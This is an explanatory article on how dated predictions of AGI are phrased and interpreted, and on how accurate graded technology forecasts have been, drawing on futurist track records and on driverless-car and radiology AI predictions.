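# Dated predictions of AI's arrival: how they spread and how accurate such forecasts have been

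## What does a forecast such as "AGI by 2027" actually say?

A dated forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) gives a year or period in which the technology will reach some milestone. Researchers have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s, and company leaders, investors, professional forecasters and politicians now make them too. Most recent ones concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A forecaster's view of when a milestone will arrive is called a "timeline". Many early predictions of human-level AI named dates that passed without it, while most forecasts of AI progress made since about 2021 have underestimated its pace.

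A complete dated forecast has four parts: an event, a definition of the event, a date, and a probability that the event happens by that date. An invented example is: "There is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, where AGI means a system on sale that can do any remote office job as well as a typical employee." Shortening this to "AGI by 2027" drops the probability and the definition. Readers then can't tell a 30% chance from a 95% chance, and they may agree on the year while picturing very different machines. A forecast that loses its date ("AGI is coming") can never turn out wrong, because there is always more time. The original event can also be lost, for instance when a reporter writes "superintelligence" where the forecaster wrote "AGI".

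Some published forecasts are this short. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published that year's *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field. The last of its nine predictions is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that it comes with no definition or calculation, only the remark that AI is advancing very fast. At the end of 2027 one reader will be able to claim that AGI is here and another that it is far away, and the prediction will give them no way to settle the disagreement. In its defence, Lee suggests that leaving out a definition may be honest, because nobody agrees on what AGI is and the choice of definition largely determines the answer. That defence is weak, since a forecaster who is unsure which definition to use can pick two and give a date for each.

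### One distribution, several dates

Someone who thinks carefully about timing rarely has a single year in mind. A probability distribution spreads 100% of probability over all possible arrival years, including "never". Suppose that a forecaster drew up this one in early 2025:

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
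| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031–2040 | 22% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The modal year is the single year with the highest probability, here 2027. (The 22% for 2031–2040 is larger, but it covers ten years at roughly 2% each.) The median year is the year by which the running total reaches 50%, here 2029. The chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027 is 100% minus 30%, or 70%. So this forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year, give slightly better than even odds of AGI by the end of 2029, and say that AGI will probably not have arrived by the end of 2027. A listener who hears only that 2027 is the most likely year will think she expects AGI that year, though she gives it only a 20% chance.

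Even the word "by" is ambiguous. Her probability is 10% if "by 2027" means before that year begins and 30% if it means before the year ends.

The mode comes before the median here, as it often does in forecasts of this kind. A technology cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late, so the distribution has a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later without changing the mode. Confusing the two can make a forecaster seem to have changed her mind when she hasn't. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with newer figures based on medians. The same comparison would make the forecaster above appear to have postponed AGI by two years, though her forecast is unchanged.

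The group also distinguishes a third figure, the date a forecasting model produces when its makers set every uncertain input to its own median and run the model once. This can be mistaken for the model's median forecast, which comes from running the model thousands of times with different inputs and taking the median of the results. The two dates sometimes differ noticeably.

What about the average year? There isn't one, as long as "never" has any weight. To take an average one must put a number on every outcome, and "never" has no year. Any stand-in decides the result. If 2100 replaces "later or never" in the table, the average comes out at about 2040, and if 3000 replaces it, at about 2175. Treat "never" as infinitely late and the average is infinite. The median stays at 2029 throughout, because it depends only on where the running total crosses 50%. (If "never" had more than half the probability,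 there would be no median year either.)

Some forecasters avoid the problem by giving a date that assumes the event happens at all. Removing the last row of the table leaves 85 percentage points of probability, half of which lie before the end of 2028. The median therefore moves a year earlier, even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI haven't changed.

### How far the definition moves the date

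The date a forecast gives can depend heavily on how it defines the milestone. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and asked them about two similar-sounding milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor.

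That gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts assigns versions of its questions at random, according to its *FAQ* on the method, so the wording is a likelier cause of the gap than differences between respondents. Perhaps people picture a list of chores when they read "task" and a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation". Whatever the reason, the answers do not show one settled belief about when machines will overtake people, and quoting 2047 alone gives the false impression that they do. The same respondents put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2027, which a careless reader could have turned into "AGI by 2027".

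The answer also depends on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a milestone has, for example, a 50% chance of being feasible, and others for the probability that it will be feasible by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, estimates that framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. One response is to pool the questions and report a range. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this with the 2023 data, combining HLMI and full automation, and finds a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range represents what the surveyed researchers believed better than the median for either milestone.

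When a forecast was made also matters, because forecasts can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts then surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. By then the answers were almost two years old, and a good deal had happened in AI since the survey.

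The most careful recent definition of AGI belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also questions superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. In the panel's eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports, AGI is a commercially available system that passes two tests:

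- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

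These experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is the 80% chance that it comes at all multiplied by the 50% chance that it comes by then if it does. The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. This arithmetic is rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but the year of even odds is still later than 2050. The heading in the institute's own summary leaves out the condition and gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050".

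LEAP's AGI should be easier to build than HLMI, because it needs no physical skill, may fail at a tenth of the tasks, and may cost five times as much as a person. Yet its median date is 2050, even with the helpful condition, while HLMI's was 2047 in a survey made more than two years earlier. Differences in definition therefore cannot account for all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues reach the same view, noting that people with similar training who look at the same data still come to very different conclusions about timing.

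A definition can also be too strict in some ways and too loose in others. Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, runs a much-quoted question on AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that the question's definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so a system that could do most remote jobs might fail the test. But the definition doesn't require the ability to pursue a goal over a long period or any original scientific insight, so a system might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

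### Scenarios, deployment and conditions

Some dates come from scenarios rather than forecasts. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which need not be the one its authors think most likely. The best-known dated example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, whose authors say they were never confident of that year. A scenario has to place its events in particular months, so its dates suggest more precision than anyone has. Each added detail also makes the story less probable, even if it makes it more convincing. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Scenarios can still be useful for planning. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are.

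A date for a capability is also different from a date for its use. Sarma and colleagues separate three targets: what the technology can do, when organisations start using it, and when society changes as a result. An AI system might be able to do an accountant's whole job in 2030 while most firms still employ accountants in 2040 because of contracts, liability law or distrust. AI Impacts asks about feasibility and defines full automation in terms of machines that "could be built", so even its 2116 date is for capability. Sarma and colleagues describe that figure as requiring economic deployment, but the survey's wording does not support this. LEAP's definition falls between capability and use, since the system must be on the market at a tolerable price but nobody has to buy it.

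Forecasts also come with conditions. AI Impacts tells its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which excludes a large war, for example. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new AI Futures Project forecasts for two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters all think it will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

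The assumption of no slowdown matters because the forecasters also call for a pause. If companies or governments paused and 2027 went by without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast would not have failed, since its condition would not have been met. To turn such a forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to add a political judgment about how likely a slowdown is. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% plus 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%, which is slightly below even although the estimate for a world without a slowdown is still 60%.

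### How anyone could tell whether it was right

Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. They are easier to apply when they include numbers. In 2025, the *State of AI Report* made a prediction about AI agents that shop for people, with thresholds of 5% of large retailers' online sales and $5 billion in advertising. Lee writes that agents did begin to buy things but reached neither threshold, and the report marked its own prediction as a miss.

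AGI has no such figure, so LEAP lets the panel decide by majority. This gives a clear answer but changes the question slightly, because panelists are now forecasting one another's opinions. The comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's 2025 announcement, show how easily this misleads. One question asked what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. The institute's first summary presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. But a forecaster could expect 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be nearly certain that progress will not be rapid. The institute corrected the summary after readers objected.

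Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About three in ten of the events to which she gives a 30% chance should occur. One date therefore tells us little about her calibration. The forecaster in the table gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, so it would be unremarkable whether it arrived then or not. Judging her takes many forecasts that have already resolved, and Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks them for the arrival of AGI. Shorter-range forecasts of AI progress do resolve, and Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and superforecasters underestimated it even more.

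## How accurate have experts' long-range technology forecasts been?

Too few AGI forecasts have come due to measure anyone's calibration, but many technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s have, and researchers have graded several large sets of them. The share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from how they graded the forecasts, especially whether a technology had to arrive near its forecast date or merely before a deadline.

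The most famous set of long-range technology forecasts appeared in 1967 in *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. The book lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely" in the last third of the 20th century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate every item from 1 (a truly remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for "not yet". About 45 of the 100 items passed, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

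About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The forecasts the judges rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were near the bottom. Albright argues that computing capability was already rising steadily and costs were falling in 1967, so forecasters could extend an existing trend. Hibernation had no such trend because it depended on a discovery that nobody had made.

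Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar divide. They took 81 statements about land warfare technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army technologists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

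### Arriving on time and arriving at all

The scoring was generous, so the average of 0.76 is less impressive than it looks for forecasts made so far ahead. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, any advanced country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. No army had to adopt the system, and it could have appeared at any time up to 2020. A weapon forecast for 2020 that appeared in 2003 counted as entirely true, even though the date was 17 years off.

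In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues used a harder test, as part of a project for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A technology predicted in 1990 for 2010, for example, had to arrive between 2004 and 2016. By this standard, 38–39% of forecasts made up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer ones. The sample was 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). An extension of the project checked 1,055 forecasts, and the shorter ones again did better.

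Fye and colleagues also compared forecasting methods. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts. Asking experts gave the largest number of forecasts whose events had happened, whether or not on time. They concluded that asking experts works best for predicting whether something will occur, and that quantitative methods work best for predicting when.

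Two studies by closely related teams agree that trends are better than expert opinion for predicting when something will happen, but they disagree on whether experts are good at predicting if it will happen at all. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the earlier study's method to 435 forecasts of ten years or more, on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Extending quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinion 16%. Experts also did worst at predicting whether events would happen. In the sample used for the statistics, 19 of the 58 events they forecast had happened, against 52 of 78 for quantitative trends. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the result may reflect one bad study rather than a general weakness of experts.

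| Forecasts | Number graded | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000* (1967) | 100 | 33 | Judges thought it had happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Land warfare in 2020 (1990s) | 81 | 20–30 | Technology existed somewhere by 2020 | Average score 0.76 |
| Defense Department sample | 310 | Up to 20 | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
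| 16 reports on many subjects (1964–2000) | 435 | 10 or more | Same 30% rule, or within the forecast's own range of dates | 35% |

Mullins found that forecasts were no less accurate over longer periods, with success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for those looking more than 20 years ahead. The 30% rule helps explain this because it allows longer forecasts a larger error. A ten-year forecast has a six-year window in which to succeed and a 30-year forecast has an 18-year window, so similar success rates don't mean similar precision about dates.

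Both teams report that events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. This comparison covers only events that have happened, so it does not show that forecasters have no general bias towards optimism. In Mullins's statistical sample, 236 of the 423 events had happened and 187 had not. If half of the 236 came later than forecast, adding the 187 brings the share of forecasts that were too early to 72%. That figure is too high, because some of the 187 concerned growth rates or stable conditions, which have no arrival date. The forecasts still lean clearly towards optimism once events that had not happened are included, and for a technology such as AGI, failure to arrive is one of the main possibilities.

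### Doubts about the grading

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how far to rely on long-range forecasts when giving money away. He began with Kahn and Wiener's list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), he accepted Albright's ratings without redoing them and examined how much they could show.

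Vague wording made some of the items hard to judge. Judges largely agreed about "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers", because satellite dishes on roofs are easy to see. They disagreed about "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". One judge might count a new kind of exercise class while another might expect a drug or a machine, and both readings would be fair. The judges also differed greatly in how many of the 100 items they thought had happened, so a different panel could have produced a different total.

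It is also hard to tell how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue "a great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true. They may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the items each had a great likelihood, which might mean any probability from 65% up.

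He prefers the harder reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which the two men rated at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That gives each a probability between 17% and 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given every item on the first a better than 83% chance. About 45% of the first list came true. Even the softer reading implies at least 58 successes (90 items at 65% each), so they were overconfident either way. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions are right 70–80% of the time.

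Three years later Muehlhauser published a wider review for Open Philanthropy, and his main finding was that past forecasting exercises are difficult to learn from. Some old forecasts are easy to check, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others are too vague to check. For example, a 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else. Mullins found another forecast from 1964 that soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but such a weapon, the bazooka, had already existed since 1942.

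Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Being right half the time would show good calibration if they were 50% confident in each forecast, but overconfidence if they were 90% confident.

Success rates also depend on how hard the predictions were. A forecaster can score 100% by predicting only what everybody expects, so a success rate means little without a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend. Long-range studies almost never include one. Kott and Perconti describe an exception, in which researchers in 1981 wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something, but their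 72% success rate was only 22 percentage points better than chance.

Mullins calculated a baseline success rate of 21% for random guessing and reported that every method beat it, but her test doesn't support this. It could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that doesn't mean the method is better. The expert forecasts in the sample she tested succeeded 17% of the time, below the baseline. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, wasn't convinced by the baseline and advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

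Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, because in many of these exercises nobody planned to check the forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could find, the people behind the most prominent forecasts never checked them.

Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to grade, and Mullins could check only 435 of 761 usable forecasts. If people who write checkable forecasts also think harder about them, these samples make forecasters in general look more accurate than they were. The studies also don't count technologies that arrived without any of the sampled forecasters predicting them. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the difficulties of grading, because a country can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one it predicted that never came.

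Lenient judging can also raise a score considerably. Kott and Perconti's score of 0.76 becomes 81% if every statement that was at least half true counts as right, and 89% if a forecast only had to point to a promising direction of research. But when a source said that a technology might be available if research went well, they turned this into a flat statement that it would be. That is unfair to careful forecasters and removes the information needed to judge their calibration.

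### The dispute over famous futurists

A common objection to Karnofsky's view that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history is that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future, so there is no reason to listen now. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, worked with the consultancy Arb Research to test that premise. They chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because all three had made many predictions and none was famous for getting them right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, ignored the novels and scored the predictions it found.

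| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

These predictions looked 30 or more years ahead, and some were strikingly accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that people in 2014 would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly. Of his 17 predictions that Arb considered difficult and could clearly score, only one was correct, and several of his hits were as safe as predicting that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky calls the three collectively "mediocre" but not hopeless, and admits he has no benchmark for what counts as "fine".

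A few months later, the programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the people himself, and graded their predictions as written. Many were too vague or too distant to score. Of those he could score, the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10% right and Ray Kurzweil, perhaps the best-known futurist alive, got 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, based on the roughly half of his 1997 book that Luu read.

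Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were correct. According to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, 115 of 147 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct". Luu's figure of 7% comes from the list that Diamandis cited. Karnofsky relies on two other assessments, both of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Among the predictions about 2009, true or weakly true ones were about as numerous as false or weakly false ones, but among those about 2019, the false ones were almost three times as numerous. Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy therefore range from 7% to 86%, depending on which predictions the grader includes and how strictly the grader reads them.

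Luu's treatment of Steve Yegge, a software engineer who made nine predictions about his own industry in 2004, illustrates how much strictness can affect a score. Yegge gets 50% if his predictions are graded as written, but seven or eight out of nine (78–89%) if he only needs to have the general direction right. Lenient grading therefore raises his score by 30 to 40 percentage points, which is about the size of the gap between Luu's futurists and Karnofsky's writers. Luu objects to counting "weakly true" as true, since a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written.

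Graders can differ even when they use the same rules. Spicer (2025), in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model score the predictions in one Asimov article with Arb's scoring system. The model gave the same score as Arb's human graders for seven of the ten predictions both had found, and was generally harsher.

The two men also chose different kinds of forecasters to assess. Professional futurists attract attention by predicting enormous changes, most of which don't happen on schedule. Clarke often predicted that progress would be unexciting, which is easier to get right. Luu found his more accurate predictors, including Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s, by searching his memory, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. He thinks they succeeded because they knew their subjects in depth, which is plausible, but a handful of people he already remembered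 as right is a weak test of that explanation.

The two assessments also differ in whether the predictions had dates. Most of the science-fiction writers' predictions had none, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 of the writers' predictions were difficult, purely about technology and tied to a definite date. Of those, 11 were right, seven wrong and seven ambiguous. Karnofsky's percentages are therefore mainly evidence about *whether* the predicted things happened. Kurzweil's predictions were for particular years, so grading them as written also means grading their timing.

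Together, the two assessments suggest that thoughtful people who speculate about technology decades ahead are right often enough to be worth hearing, but much less often than they or their admirers believe. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but rejects the claim that they had nothing useful to say. Luu has strong evidence that they were overconfident but weaker evidence that their forecasts were useless, because he grades a prediction that comes true ten years late as a failure, even though it may still have been worth knowing.

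### What carries over to AGI

AI belongs to computing, the field with the best forecasting record. Albright found that forecasts were most accurate in computing, Kott and Perconti found the same for information technology, and Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic machines more accurate than others. If this is because computing produces long, steady, measurable trends, AI forecasts that extend such trends deserve more trust than those that depend on a breakthrough.

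But trends have misled forecasters too. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observed that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. The same method would have predicted too little only in electronics. According to Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), many major studies of the previous 50 years overestimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000, because forecasters gave too little weight to surprises. Computing forecasts have succeeded partly because computing's trend continued when these others did not.

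Extrapolating a trend also requires measuring it accurately. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

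A forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon foresaw in 1998 that telephone lines would become much cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 homes would have a great many of them. The price fell, but people had no use for the extra lines. AGI forecasts involve a similar step. Forecasters can plot computing power and test scores, but they have to judge what level would correspond to AGI.

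The faster the trend, the less an error about that height changes the forecast date, provided that the trend stays fast. Suppose that a measure of AI ability doubles every four months and a forecaster sets the level needed for AGI 16 times too low. Sixteen is four doublings, so her date is 16 months too early. If the measure doubles once a year, the same mistake makes her date four years too early. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has yet had, it is more like hibernation than satellite television, and extending the line on the graph can't give a date for it.

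Karnofsky argues that predictions about transformative AI need to be right only about half the time to be worth taking seriously. This is reasonable as a claim about whether such AI will come this century, but it doesn't support any particular year. Under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, a forecast made at the end of 2026 that AGI will arrive at the end of 2030 would succeed only if AGI arrived within about 14 months of the predicted date. Fewer than four in ten of the technology forecasts they checked with that lead time were that close, and most of those concerned events far easier to recognise than AGI.

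## How have dates set by industry fared?

Most of the technology forecasts that researchers have graded came from analysts, writers and expert panels. Companies publish dates too, often for products they are building. They know more about those products than outsiders do, but they gain more from predicting an early date. Driverless cars are the clearest example. AI in radiology, fusion power and solar power are useful comparisons, because many of the people who set dates for them had nothing to sell.

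A predicted date can turn out wrong because the technology doesn't work by then, or because it works but few people use it. Speakers who benefit from an early date can contribute to either failure by picking one that the engineering doesn't support.

### Driverless cars

In September 2012 California's governor visited Google to sign a bill allowing tests of self-driving cars on public roads. The Mountain View Voice (2012) reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that people could "count on one hand" the years until they could experience the technology. But according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), he predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

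In 2017 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began giving selected members of the public rides with a safety driver at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened fully driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. The five-year promise came true if rides with a safety driver count, and was about three years too early if they don't. The ten-year prediction came true, though only as a taxi service in one area.

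Elon Musk's dates for Tesla are easier to judge. In 2016 the company began selling a feature it called "Full Self-Driving Capability", and Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. In April 2019 he told investors that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis". According to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he predicted that the cars would drive themselves to Tesla's own satisfaction by the second quarter of 2020 and that regulators somewhere would approve them later that year. Tesla missed the first of these dates, so the delay can't be blamed on regulators. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with safety staff in the cars. In spring 2026 it still operated only there, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that only a limited number of its cars ran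 without a human backup.

In an August 2016 press release reproduced by Electrek (2016), Ford said it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021". In October 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the technology, and Argo closed. Ford's explanation, which The Robot Report quotes, was mainly technical. The company said wide deployment still needed breakthroughs in cheap and reliable sensors, in algorithms that run on limited computing power, and in neural networks that drive more safely than people.

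Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off", as Fortune (2022) reported. Four years later, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and gave more than 500,000 rides a week in 14 cities, according to the investment research site Sacra. Farley may still be right about profit, but his forecast can't be graded because it has no date. He was also explaining why Ford had closed a costly project, which gave him a reason to make the technology sound distant.

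Waymo's fleet is about 0.4% of the million robotaxis that Musk promised for 2020. Its technology works, but how fast it can spread is uncertain. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the state regulator's data, that Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles without a passenger in September 2026. Waymo's own targets also look too early. It aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, about twice the figure for early November. It also reportedly wants 8,000 cars by then and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If Waymo misses these targets, the likely reasons are the supply of cars, permits and demand.

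### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to invent the kind of AI called deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. The New Republic quotes this hedge, but others leave it out. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), for example, records a forecast for 2021 and marks it as missed. The forecast now counts as missed even with the hedge, because the ten years ran out in November 2026.

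The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans from his advice about training. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work, how insurers pay and what radiologists do all day.

The advice was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts that year. Britain is short of 2,300 radiologists. A doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

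The prediction about scans did better, at least in the laboratory. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that in 2017, a year after Hinton spoke, a model called CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. But most models look for a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Their accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. In 2021, AI could outperform radiologists on particular tests but could not do all their reading in an ordinary hospital. Broader systems are arriving. In September 2026, Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* reported that the journal *Science* had published a general medical-imaging model from Alibaba.

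Better models alone would not have replaced radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Demand has also grown, with caseloads rising 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In Britain, 75% of radiology departments now use AI, but the Royal College of Radiologists reports in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* that AI is not yet reducing radiologists' overall workload.

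Hinton has since explained his mistake. In Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said that he had not expected cheaper readings to lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist, did not much like people and only interpreted scans. In a late 2024 talk, transcribed in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that he had been wrong by a factor of two or possibly three. That understates the error. In the same talk, he expected AI to read almost all scans in "maybe ten years", or by about 2034. That is 18 years after his 2016 forecast, which is 3.6 times his original figure of five years and 1.8 times his outer figure of ten. The new forecast is also more modest, since a doctor would still check the results.

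The forecast has come closer to the truth where the work is narrower. iKang, a Chinese company that sells routine health check-ups, had AI read every scan first and moved most of the remaining work to 16 regional centres. It cut its radiologists from about 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year, according to *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026). The figures come from the company, and part of the reduction came from pooling work that small branches had done separately. Even so, the case weakens Gans's suggestion that radiology should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers, because payment rules and liability law give American radiologists protection that most office workers lack.

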